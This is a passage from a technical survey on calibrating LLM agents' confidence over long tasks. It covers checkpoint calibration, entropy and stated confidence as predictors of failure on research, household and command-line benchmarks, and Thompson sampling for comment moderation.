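The bound applies to the product of the actual step accuracies, but an agent in use can multiply only its own confidences. Lin and colleagues measured both sources of error with Qwen2.5-32B. They gave it chains of four unrelated questions, either in one shared context or in separate ones, and counted a chain as a success if all four answers were right. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge), with 150 chains in each condition.

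| Questions and context | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chains right | ECE of the product | Correlation of step errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K, separate | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, shared | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, separate | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

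For GSM8K in a shared context, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840. The product of the actual accuracies was 0.372, and the fraction of chains that succeeded was 0.420. Overconfidence at individual steps therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by only 0.048. Correcting the step confidences would have removed most of the error here.

Errors are less likely to spread between unrelated questions, so these correlations probably understate those in real agent tasks. The one positive result is weak because its interval barely excludes zero and Lin and colleagues did not correct for testing four conditions.

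### When the agent can retry or undo a step

The product also assumes that no later action can repair an error. Suppose a step succeeds on the first try 90% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and tries once more at no cost. If steps are otherwise independent, the chance of completing 20 of them depends heavily on the second try:

| Success rate of the second try | Success rate of the step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
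|---|---|---|
| No second try | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Second attempts are often less reliable than first ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older result for SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

Repairs also use up steps. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands, with a limit of 50 steps. The simulator includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain to the goal, so they could see when an action moved the agent backwards and whether the agent recovered the lost ground. Of 512 episodes, 201 contained an error. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the agent's stated confidence in that action was 0.86. The agent returned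 to its earlier distance from the goal in 60% of these episodes (95% interval 51% to 69%), but completed the task in only 10% (6% to 15%).

Lin and colleagues conclude that these runs fail because of the steps spent undoing the damage. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, since about 78% of the episodes without an error must have succeeded to give the overall success rate of 51.4%. But some chores are much harder than others, and a hard chore could cause both the early error and the eventual failure.

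### Deciding whether a step was right

Most tasks have no planner to label each step, and later events can change whether an earlier step counts as right. Oh and colleagues found few agent benchmarks that evaluate individual turns. Automatic labelling is still unreliable, even for runs known to have failed. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that did better than those it was compared with, but it identified the exact step responsible for a failure in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

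The answer also depends on what "right" means. In the coin example, a step is right if it achieves its own immediate goal. One could instead call a step right only if the task can still succeed afterwards. Step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, so step 1 would never be right under this definition. A confidence of 0.5 in step 1 would be miscalibrated, and the example would no longer be a counterexample. Lin and colleagues point out that this definition makes the steps combine correctly, but that nobody can observe whether a step is right in this sense while the agent is working. Estimating whether it is right amounts to estimating the chance that the whole task will succeed.

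Even with ALFWorld's planner, the correlation between a clean record and getting the next step right depends heavily on the label. The table shows this correlation with 95% intervals. Lin and colleagues calculated it within repeated attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty between games don't explain it.

| A step is right if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't increase the distance to the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
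| The simulator allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| It reduces the distance to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

With the lenient label in the top row, about 96% of Llama's steps count as right, which leaves few errors to correlate. But the effect of even a small correlation grows over many steps. For Qwen, the product of the step accuracies over 20 steps was 0.490, while the fraction of runs with no error was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the fraction was 0.274. Part of this difference probably arises because the products pool all games, and some games are harder than others.

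### Calibration at checkpoints

A forecast for the whole task avoids the need for step labels. At each checkpoint t, here after every step, the agent or a separate program gives a probability R̂_t that the task will eventually succeed, and one compares it with the final outcome Y. Lin and colleagues call the forecasts calibrated if

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat R_t=r)=r\quad\text{for every checkpoint } t \text{ and every forecast } r$$

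The condition has to hold separately at each checkpoint, counting only the runs that get that far.

Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), pools the forecasts from all checkpoints and computes an ordinary ECE against the final outcomes. Every checkpoint counts equally, so longer runs have more influence.

Pooling checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 70 succeed, and always forecasts 0.60. At the first checkpoint it is underconfident by 0.10. Fifty attempts then finish successfully, leaving 20 that will succeed and 30 that will fail, so at the second checkpoint the agent is overconfident by 0.20. Over all 150 checkpoints, the success rate is 90/150, or 0.60, which matches the forecast, so TC-ECE is zero.

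Calculating the ECE separately for each step prevents this cancellation, but few runs reach the late steps, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, the average forecast minus the success rate at each step. This needs less data and shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

### Overconfidence late in the run

Lin and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-32B as an agent that searches for articles to answer HotpotQA questions. It made 300 attempts of up to six steps, and at each step it stated its chance of success. The pooled TC-ECE was 0.125 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.165). The last column shows the gap after they corrected the pooled forecasts with a single isotonic regression.

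| Step | Runs | Success rate | Stated chance of success | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent became less confident after step 3, but not by enough. Most successful runs had finished by then, and most of the runs that continued were failing. The correction cut TC-ECE to a low 0.028, but it didn't fix the overconfidence in later steps because most of the data came from the first three.

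The ECE at the worst step would not have been convincing evidence of this drift. It was 2.3 times the pooled ECE, but when Lin and colleagues simulated forecasts that were perfectly calibrated at every step, the typical ratio was 2.2.

They then repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran the two open models in ALFWorld. In HotpotQA, "early" means steps 1 and 2 and "late" means steps 4 to 6. In ALFWorld, the terms mean the first ten and last ten of the 50 steps.

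| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap (95% interval) | Late gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7% | −0.096 (−0.149 to −0.041) | +0.286 (0.144 to 0.415) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7% | +0.245 (0.194 to 0.297) | +0.608 (0.333 to 0.843) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4% | −0.117 (−0.180 to −0.052) | +0.420 (0.362 to 0.480) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7% | +0.301 (0.240 to 0.356) | +0.832 (0.790 to 0.867) |

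Overconfidence at late checkpoints appeared with every model, although Gemini's figure covers only 13 of these checkpoints. Gemini solved more questions than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their individual actions but overconfident about the task. Qwen's confidence in its actions was below their accuracy by 0.225 early in the run and by 0.311 late in the run. The underconfidence again depends on the lenient label, which counts an action as right even if it achieves nothing. Still, adjusting the agent's confidence in its steps would not have shown how to adjust its forecast for the task.

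Lin and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the method, not as a benchmark. The only frontier model did the short task, where two thirds of Qwen2.5-32B's runs lasted exactly three steps. The long runs come from one simulated environment. The Llama results exclude 96 episodes because the planner took too long in three of the 16 batches. All the forecasts are stated confidences, so they don't show whether token probabilities or ensembles would drift the same way.

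### Stated confidence against the step number

An agent's forecast is useful only if it adds to what a supervisor can already see. Lin and colleagues compared the forecast with a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. AUROC here measures how well a forecast ranks checkpoints from successful runs above those from failed ones.

| Model and task | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
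|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated chance of success | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
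| | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted a run's outcome better than the model's stated chance of success, on all three measures and for both models. Successful runs tend to finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit, so a high step number suggests failure. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, so a supervisor would have done better to ignore them.

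On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference remained significant for Gemini because its runs were so short that the step number had an AUROC of only 0.495. Gemini's probabilities were still much less accurate than the baseline's.

The product's good ranking in ALFWorld may come largely from the same source. Each additional step multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so it falls as a run gets longer even if the individual confidences are uninformative. A supervisor could get a similar ranking by counting steps.

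Recalibrating Llama's forecasts cut their calibration error (TC-ECE) to below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, which means they distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. The correction had replaced nearly every forecast with 0.11, the success rate over all checkpoints. The success rate over runs was higher, at 31.7%, because failed runs last longer and contribute more checkpoints.

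A few completed runs with known outcomes can be enough to improve calibration. On HotpotQA, fitting either the correction or the step-number baseline to 25 runs gave a lower TC-ECE than the stated forecast in about three quarters of repeated tests. More runs did not improve the baseline's ranking, which stayed near an AUROC of 0.56. Better ranking needs more information about each run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that uses token probabilities from every step instead of only the last. Lin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would avoid the late overconfidence.

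## Does entropy reveal early that a long agent task will fail?

Entropy does not reliably reveal early that a long agent task will fail. On long research tasks, entropy measured halfway through a run separates failures from successes only slightly better than guessing. Stated confidence is little better until the agent has finished, when it separates them well. Early warnings look stronger on some shorter tasks, partly because failure on those tasks is visible in other ways, such as the agent running out of steps.

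Most of this evidence comes from general models that developers post-trained to follow instructions and use tools. The experimenters didn't fine-tune these models on the tested tasks, whereas Shoaeinaeini and Harrison did fine-tune BERT. The results therefore show how well entropy predicts failure in current agents, but not how fine-tuning on a task would change that.

### From tokens to one number for a run

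In the gridworld, one entropy value covers a choice among five actions. An agent that writes out its reasoning and a search query has a separate distribution over its whole vocabulary, and so a separate entropy, at every token. If h_{t,j} is the entropy at token j of step t, the entropy of the step is the average

$$H_t=\frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{j=1}^{L_t}h_{t,j}$$

where L_t is the number of tokens in the step. Many model providers reveal only the few most probable tokens, so Oh and colleagues use the top five.

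The step entropies then have to be combined into one number for the run. Suppose an agent's five steps have entropies of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.34, the maximum is 0.9 and the last value is 0.1. Suppose also that the third step's entropy is high because the agent was unsure which page to open. If it then found the answer on the page it chose, the maximum overstates the risk that the run failed. The last value understates that risk if the agent opened the wrong page and never noticed.

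Wording affects all three numbers. An agent may be equally likely to begin a step with "Let" or "I" and then run the same search either way. This adds 0.69 to the entropy of that token, even though the agent has no doubt about the action. Averaging over tokens can also hide real doubt. If the agent is equally likely to choose either of two tools at one token and is certain of the other 99, the step's average entropy is only 0.007.

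Run length also affects the maximum entropy, which can only stay the same or rise as a run continues, so longer runs tend to have higher maxima whatever the agent is doing. Long passages copied from a web page lower the mean entropy, because copied tokens are easy to predict.

Tool output and user messages are harder to account for because the agent doesn't write them. Leaving them out ignores useful evidence, such as a search that returned nothing, but including them means using the agent's model to judge how predictable someone else's text is. Oh and colleagues tested this with simulated customers whose true probabilities they knew, and found that the agent's estimates differed markedly from the true probabilities. A separate model prompted to predict the next message came closer in many cases.

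The harness, the program that manages an agent's loop and tools, can also change the pattern. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran Gemma-4-31B on exam questions with images, using different harnesses. Under one harness, average entropy fell as the number of tool calls rose. Under another, it peaked after about four calls in incorrect runs, and beyond six calls it was higher in correct runs than in incorrect ones. An entropy threshold chosen for one harness may therefore fail with another.

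### Entropy in customer service tasks

Oh and colleagues tried these measures on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer by talking and calling tools. Each agent made one attempt at each of 114 tasks per domain. They averaged entropy over all the agent's steps and compared it with the agent's average stated confidence.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
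|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these values are close to chance. Entropy's best result, 0.664, is also the least certain because it is based on only four failures (a 96.5% success rate).

They also plotted uncertainty during the runs. The curves for successful and failed runs overlapped throughout, and in the telecom domain uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than of successful ones. One possible reason is that many steps have several good actions, which raises entropy just as two equally good moves do in the gridworld. Oh and colleagues also argue that averaging uncertainty over all steps treats a clarifying question like any other step, although the reply may resolve the agent's uncertainty.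 They outline a measure that would subtract uncertainty when the agent gathers useful information, but it is hard to estimate how much information each reply adds.

### Three research benchmarks, eight attempts per question

The most detailed test of early prediction is *Last Step Matters*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026). They gave a search tool and a web page reader to five open-weight models with 27 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, for a total of about 26,000 runs. Another language model checked the final answers against the correct ones.

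| Benchmark | Questions | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 200 | 32.0% | 31.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh (the Chinese counterpart) | 289 | 49.8% | 20.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 157 | 34.1% | 13.5 |

At every step, they recorded the agent's stated confidence from 0 to 100 and four measures based on token probabilities, including entropy. They reduced each series to one number in six ways: the mean, the maximum, the minimum, the last value, the average of the last three values, and the average of the last five.

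Stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 for detecting failed runs. For entropy, the maximum was the best choice in more of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark than any other summary, but its AUROC ranged from only 0.47 to 0.75. Here are the results for complete runs, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Stated confidence, last step | Entropy, last step | Entropy, maximum | Entropy, mean |
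|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The last step and the maximum do equally well on average, but the last step varies more, from 0.42 to 0.86 across the 15 combinations. With DeepSeek-V3.2, mean entropy was usually lower in failed runs than in successful ones, so a supervisor who flagged high values would mostly stop the wrong runs. Flagging low values instead would help with DeepSeek but hurt with GLM-4.7. Finding out which rule suits a new model would require completed runs with known outcomes.

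### Halfway through a run

For the early tests, Li and colleagues used runs of at least 11 steps and measured progress as a share of each run's final length. No measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

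The main prompt could have caused part of this weakness, because it asked how likely the current step was to retrieve relevant information, not whether the final answer would be right. They therefore tested Qwen3.5-122B with two other prompts that asked about eventual success, and saw the same late jump on the two BrowseComp sets.

The agents' confidence at completion ranked outcomes well but was poorly calibrated. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, the success rate was 31%, and ECE was 0.463. By completion, average confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.342. Both ECEs equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at every confidence level.

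Lin and colleagues' tests at fixed step numbers left out many successful runs at the late steps because those runs had already finished. Measuring progress as a share of each run's length keeps them in the comparison.

### When the agent changes direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one search direction for another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, and then for both together. Its confidence in these four searches fell from 70% to 55%, but it later dropped them and found the right person, Francis L. Bartels, finishing with 95% confidence.

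To detect switches, they searched the agents' text for 24 patterns such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the detector against human labels on 200 GLM-4.7 runs. Almost every switch it reported was real, but it missed about a quarter of the switches people had labeled. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs had 8.5 switches on average.

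In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was 0.3 to 0.5. Hard questions could cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how many of the eight attempts succeeded.

| Successful attempts | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
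|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 95.0% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3–5 | 86.4% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6–8 | 64.1% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Confidence became more informative in all three groups, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. But the runs were also closer to the answer five steps after the last switch, and confidence might have become more informative by the same amount over those steps without a switch. Early signals were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch, although the longer runs used for the early tests may have switched more often.

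A test on command-line tasks gives the explanation some support. In TerminalBench 2.0, commands change files and settings, so changing direction is harder than in a web search. The detector found switches in only half of the runs, and stated confidence was more informative early on.

| Model | Tasks | AUROC at 20% | At 50% | At 70% | At completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
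| | Command line | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| | Command line | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| | Command line | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

Command-line tasks also differ from search tasks in that a failed command usually prints an error message, while a search for the wrong person can still return plausible pages.

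### Restarting afterwards or interrupting midway

A supervisor who acts on confidence has to choose a threshold. For two thresholds, Li and colleagues report the share of failed runs that were flagged and the share of flags that were correct. The last column shows the approximate false-alarm rates implied by these figures and their average failure rate of 62%. The gridworld experiment lacks this number.

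| When | Flag if confidence is below | Failed runs flagged | Flags that were correct | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 62% | 68% | about 48% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 96% | 64% | about 88% |
| At completion | 0.8 | 46% | 95% | about 4% |
| At completion | 0.9 | 76% | 88% | about 17% |

Using the lower threshold to interrupt runs at their halfway point would disturb nearly half of those that were going to succeed. Many of the correctly flagged runs might also have changed direction without help.

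They then compared two existing methods on two models and all three benchmarks. AUQ checks the agent's stated confidence at every step and makes the agent reflect and replan if that confidence is below 0.8. BrowseConf-Neg waits for the final answer and, if confidence is below 0.9, restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, including those spent on reflection and retries, restarting gave higher accuracy in every case, and accuracy rose with each additional attempt.

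This is good evidence for restarting on research tasks, but it doesn't show that timing alone made the difference. A restart also gives the agent a fresh context and rules out one answer. Restarting the same number of runs at random would show how much of the gain came from using confidence.

### The spread over meanings

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose eight attempts at a question give "Francis L. Bartels" or "F. L. Bartels" five times, a second person twice and a third person once. The two spellings of Bartels fall into one group, so the groups have shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and the semantic entropy is 0.90.

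Li and colleagues computed this from the eight complete attempts of two models, and its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. The AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam for both models (0.82 against 0.74 with GLM-4.7, for example), but not on either BrowseComp set. An older version that weights each answer by its token probability did worse in all six comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.75.

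Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute to measure for agents. Eight BrowseComp attempts take about 250 steps on average, and the measure isn't available until they have all finished, so it can't give an early warning. It also produces one value for the whole set, which can show that a question is hard but not which of the eight attempts went wrong.

One could instead sample several actions at each step and group those. The resulting estimate would be available during the run, but taking eight samples would still mean generating every step eight times. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which uses uncertainty to decide when to steer an agent, leaves out sampling-based measures for this reason.

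### Repetition, stagnation and ignored feedback

An agent can repeat a failed command with very low entropy. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to catch such cases by examining how the steps relate to one another. Their method, RUPA, links each step to earlier steps it repeats, continues or offers an alternative to, and to feedback such as an error message. It also measures how far each step has drifted from the original task.

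The risk score for step t is

$$R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t$$

U_t is the step's own uncertainty, measured as entropy for the agent's text. G_t is a weighted average of the risk of related earlier steps, plus the measure of drift. The last term, m_t, is an average over all earlier steps that gives more weight to recent ones.

The weights in G_t depend on how the steps are related. Repeating an earlier step has a strength of 0.95, while just following the previous step has a strength of 0.35, and the weight falls by a fifth for each further step back. Suppose the agent repeats a search from two steps ago that had a risk of 0.9, and the step in between had a risk of 0.2. Ignoring drift and a learned factor for each relation, the weights are 0.76 and 0.35, and G_t is 0.68. The repeated search gets a high risk score even if the agent writes it with complete certainty.

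Ma and colleagues looked for the riskiest step in each failed run. These steps had an average repetition score of 0.98 and an average stagnation score of 0.88, and many also involved conflicts with feedback. But they analysed only failed runs, and successful agents may also repeat searches and commands, so these scores don't show how well repetition identifies failure.

The comparison with other methods does include successful runs. It covers τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The table gives AUROC for complete runs, averaged over the three benchmarks.

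| Model | Entropy | Best of four other methods | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA beats entropy by 0.05 to 0.10 on every model, but it beats the best alternative by only 0.01 to 0.05. The choice of model matters more than the choice of method, since plain entropy on Gemma-4-31B scores higher than RUPA does on any other model.

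With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the links with random ones lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, so the links carry information. RUPA also ranked partial runs better than the other methods on GAIA and Terminal-Bench, especially when only a small or moderate part of the run was available. Ma and colleagues tested this with only one model.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues had a similar result. They had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this gave an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for stated confidence. At completion, stated confidence was better, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for repeated failed searches. Repeated failure seems to be the more useful early sign, though 0.680 is still a weak basis for stopping a run.

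### Hard tasks and failing runs

A measure can score well in these tests by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, without detecting that a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If every run's risk score is its task's failure rate, the AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task.

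They collected repeated attempts at the same tasks and compared failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. They didn't test token entropy, but they did test the agents' behaviour, existing monitoring systems and the models' internal activity. For three Llama 3 models on programming tasks, behaviour gave these results:

| Turns observed | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC within a task |
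|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC within a task stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the AUROC also tended to fall as models got stronger, from 0.83 for the weakest to below 0.50 for the two strongest. Early warnings may therefore become less useful as agents improve.

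They also show that measuring progress as a share of the final length can make early prediction look better than it is, because nobody knows the final length while the agent is still working. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at 25% of the run, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about the same share of the run. The halfway results on research tasks, which are already weak, may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

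### Why shorter tasks look easier

Entropy predicted failure better in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). Before any extra training, its AUROC was 0.741 in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 0.667 in TextWorld (a set of text games), and 0.806 in WebShop (a simulated online shop).

Failure is easier to see in these tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) points out that an ALFWorld run usually fails by running out of steps, so the end of the run practically reveals the result. In WebShop, the text of the run contains the outcome. The paper argues that a benchmark can test confidence estimates only where failure is silent, as when a research agent submits a plausible wrong answer. In its ALFWorld test, the success rate on similar past tasks predicted the outcome before the agent acted, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the step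 number alone was a good predictor in ALFWorld.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activity after the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that such predictions reflect task difficulty. When they tried a similar method on programming tasks, the average AUROC within a task was about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, although they could identify the agent's software project almost perfectly from the internal activity. They used different models and tasks, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows why it matters to compare runs of the same task.

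*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also predicted failure from the first step, using features such as the word overlap between the question and the page a tool returned. In many runs, the experimenters had corrupted the tool's output, so the cause of failure was often visible at the first step. A research agent, by contrast, may not make its decisive mistake until much later.

Further training can also change what entropy indicates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training raised the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence to 0.722 in TextWorld but lowered entropy's from 0.667 to 0.399. High entropy had become a sign of success, so an entropy threshold chosen before training would have tended to flag the wrong runs.

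## Does acting on an uncertainty estimate improve the result?

Acting on an uncertainty estimate can improve the result, but often by less than the estimate's ability to predict failure suggests, and it can also make the result worse. An agent can use the estimate for exploration, where it tries options whose value it doesn't yet know to learn about them, or for correction, where it reflects, asks for help or hands over the decision when uncertainty is high. High uncertainty is a reason to try an action when exploring but to distrust it when correcting. The entropy-weighted advice in the gridworld was correction, because it took control away from an uncertain adviser.

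### Trying options the model is unsure about

The simplest setting for exploration is a contextual bandit. In each round, the agent sees some information (the context), picks an action and immediately receives a reward. It never learns what the other actions would have earned. The usual measure of performance is average regret, how much less the agent earns per round than the best possible policy.

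A greedy agent always picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose it moderates a forum, where holding a comment back always earns a reward of 0.5. From a few examples, it predicts that publishing a certain kind of comment earns 0.4. It will never publish such comments, so if the true value is 0.8, it will never find out.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap in three steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior, the distribution over weights that fit the data so far.
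2. Pick the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

If the prediction of 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.2, the drawn value is above 0.5 about 31% of the time, and in those cases the agent publishes. If the prediction stays at 0.4 after more examples and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, the agent publishes only about 2% of the time. The agent therefore explores less as it learns. Ensembles and dropout usually average many predictions, but Thompson sampling acts on a single draw, because the average would favour the same action every time.

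### Moderating comments with GPT-2

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested this on four sets of texts: online comments, film reviews, and two collections of tweets labelled for offensive language and hate speech. The agent's reward was 1 for publishing an acceptable text, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one and 0.5 for holding a text back. Negative film reviews counted as toxic. Each method had 20 runs per task, each with 100 rounds of 32 texts.

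The agent was GPT-2, an early language model, in its version with 124 million parameters. Felicioni and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that predicts the reward of each action, and fine-tuned all the weights after every round. They drew models in four ways:

- Dropout made a single pass, at the rate of 0.1 used in GPT-2's pretraining.
- A diagonal Laplace approximation drew every weight independently.
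- A last-layer Laplace approximation drew only the weights of the last layer, but took account of the correlations between them.
- An epinet, a small extra network, received a random vector and adjusted the prediction accordingly, so each vector acted as a different model.

They left out ensembles as too expensive. The table compares each method's regret with that of the greedy agent.

| Method | Comments | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | Hateful tweets |
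|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Lower | Similar | Similar | Lower |
| Diagonal Laplace | Lower | Similar | Lower | Lower |
| Last-layer Laplace | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Epinet | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Felicioni and colleagues repeated only the hateful-tweets task with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and last-layer Laplace also had the lowest regret there. They conclude that every form of Thompson sampling consistently beats the greedy choice. This is too strong for dropout, which only matched the greedy agent on two of the four tasks.

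The greedy agent's results varied widely between runs because it sometimes kept choosing the worse action. This can easily happen because about 36% of the online comments are toxic, so holding back every comment earns slightly more (0.50 per comment) than publishing every comment (0.46). A perfect moderator earns 0.82. If the agent comes to predict a reward below 0.5 for publishing, whatever the comment, it will stop publishing and receive no further evidence about what publishing earns.

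The experiment has no agent that explores at random, so part of the gain may come from trying more actions, regardless of the quality of the uncertainty estimate. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) tests Thompson sampling with a pretrained sequence model against a baseline that picks a random action 10% of the time.

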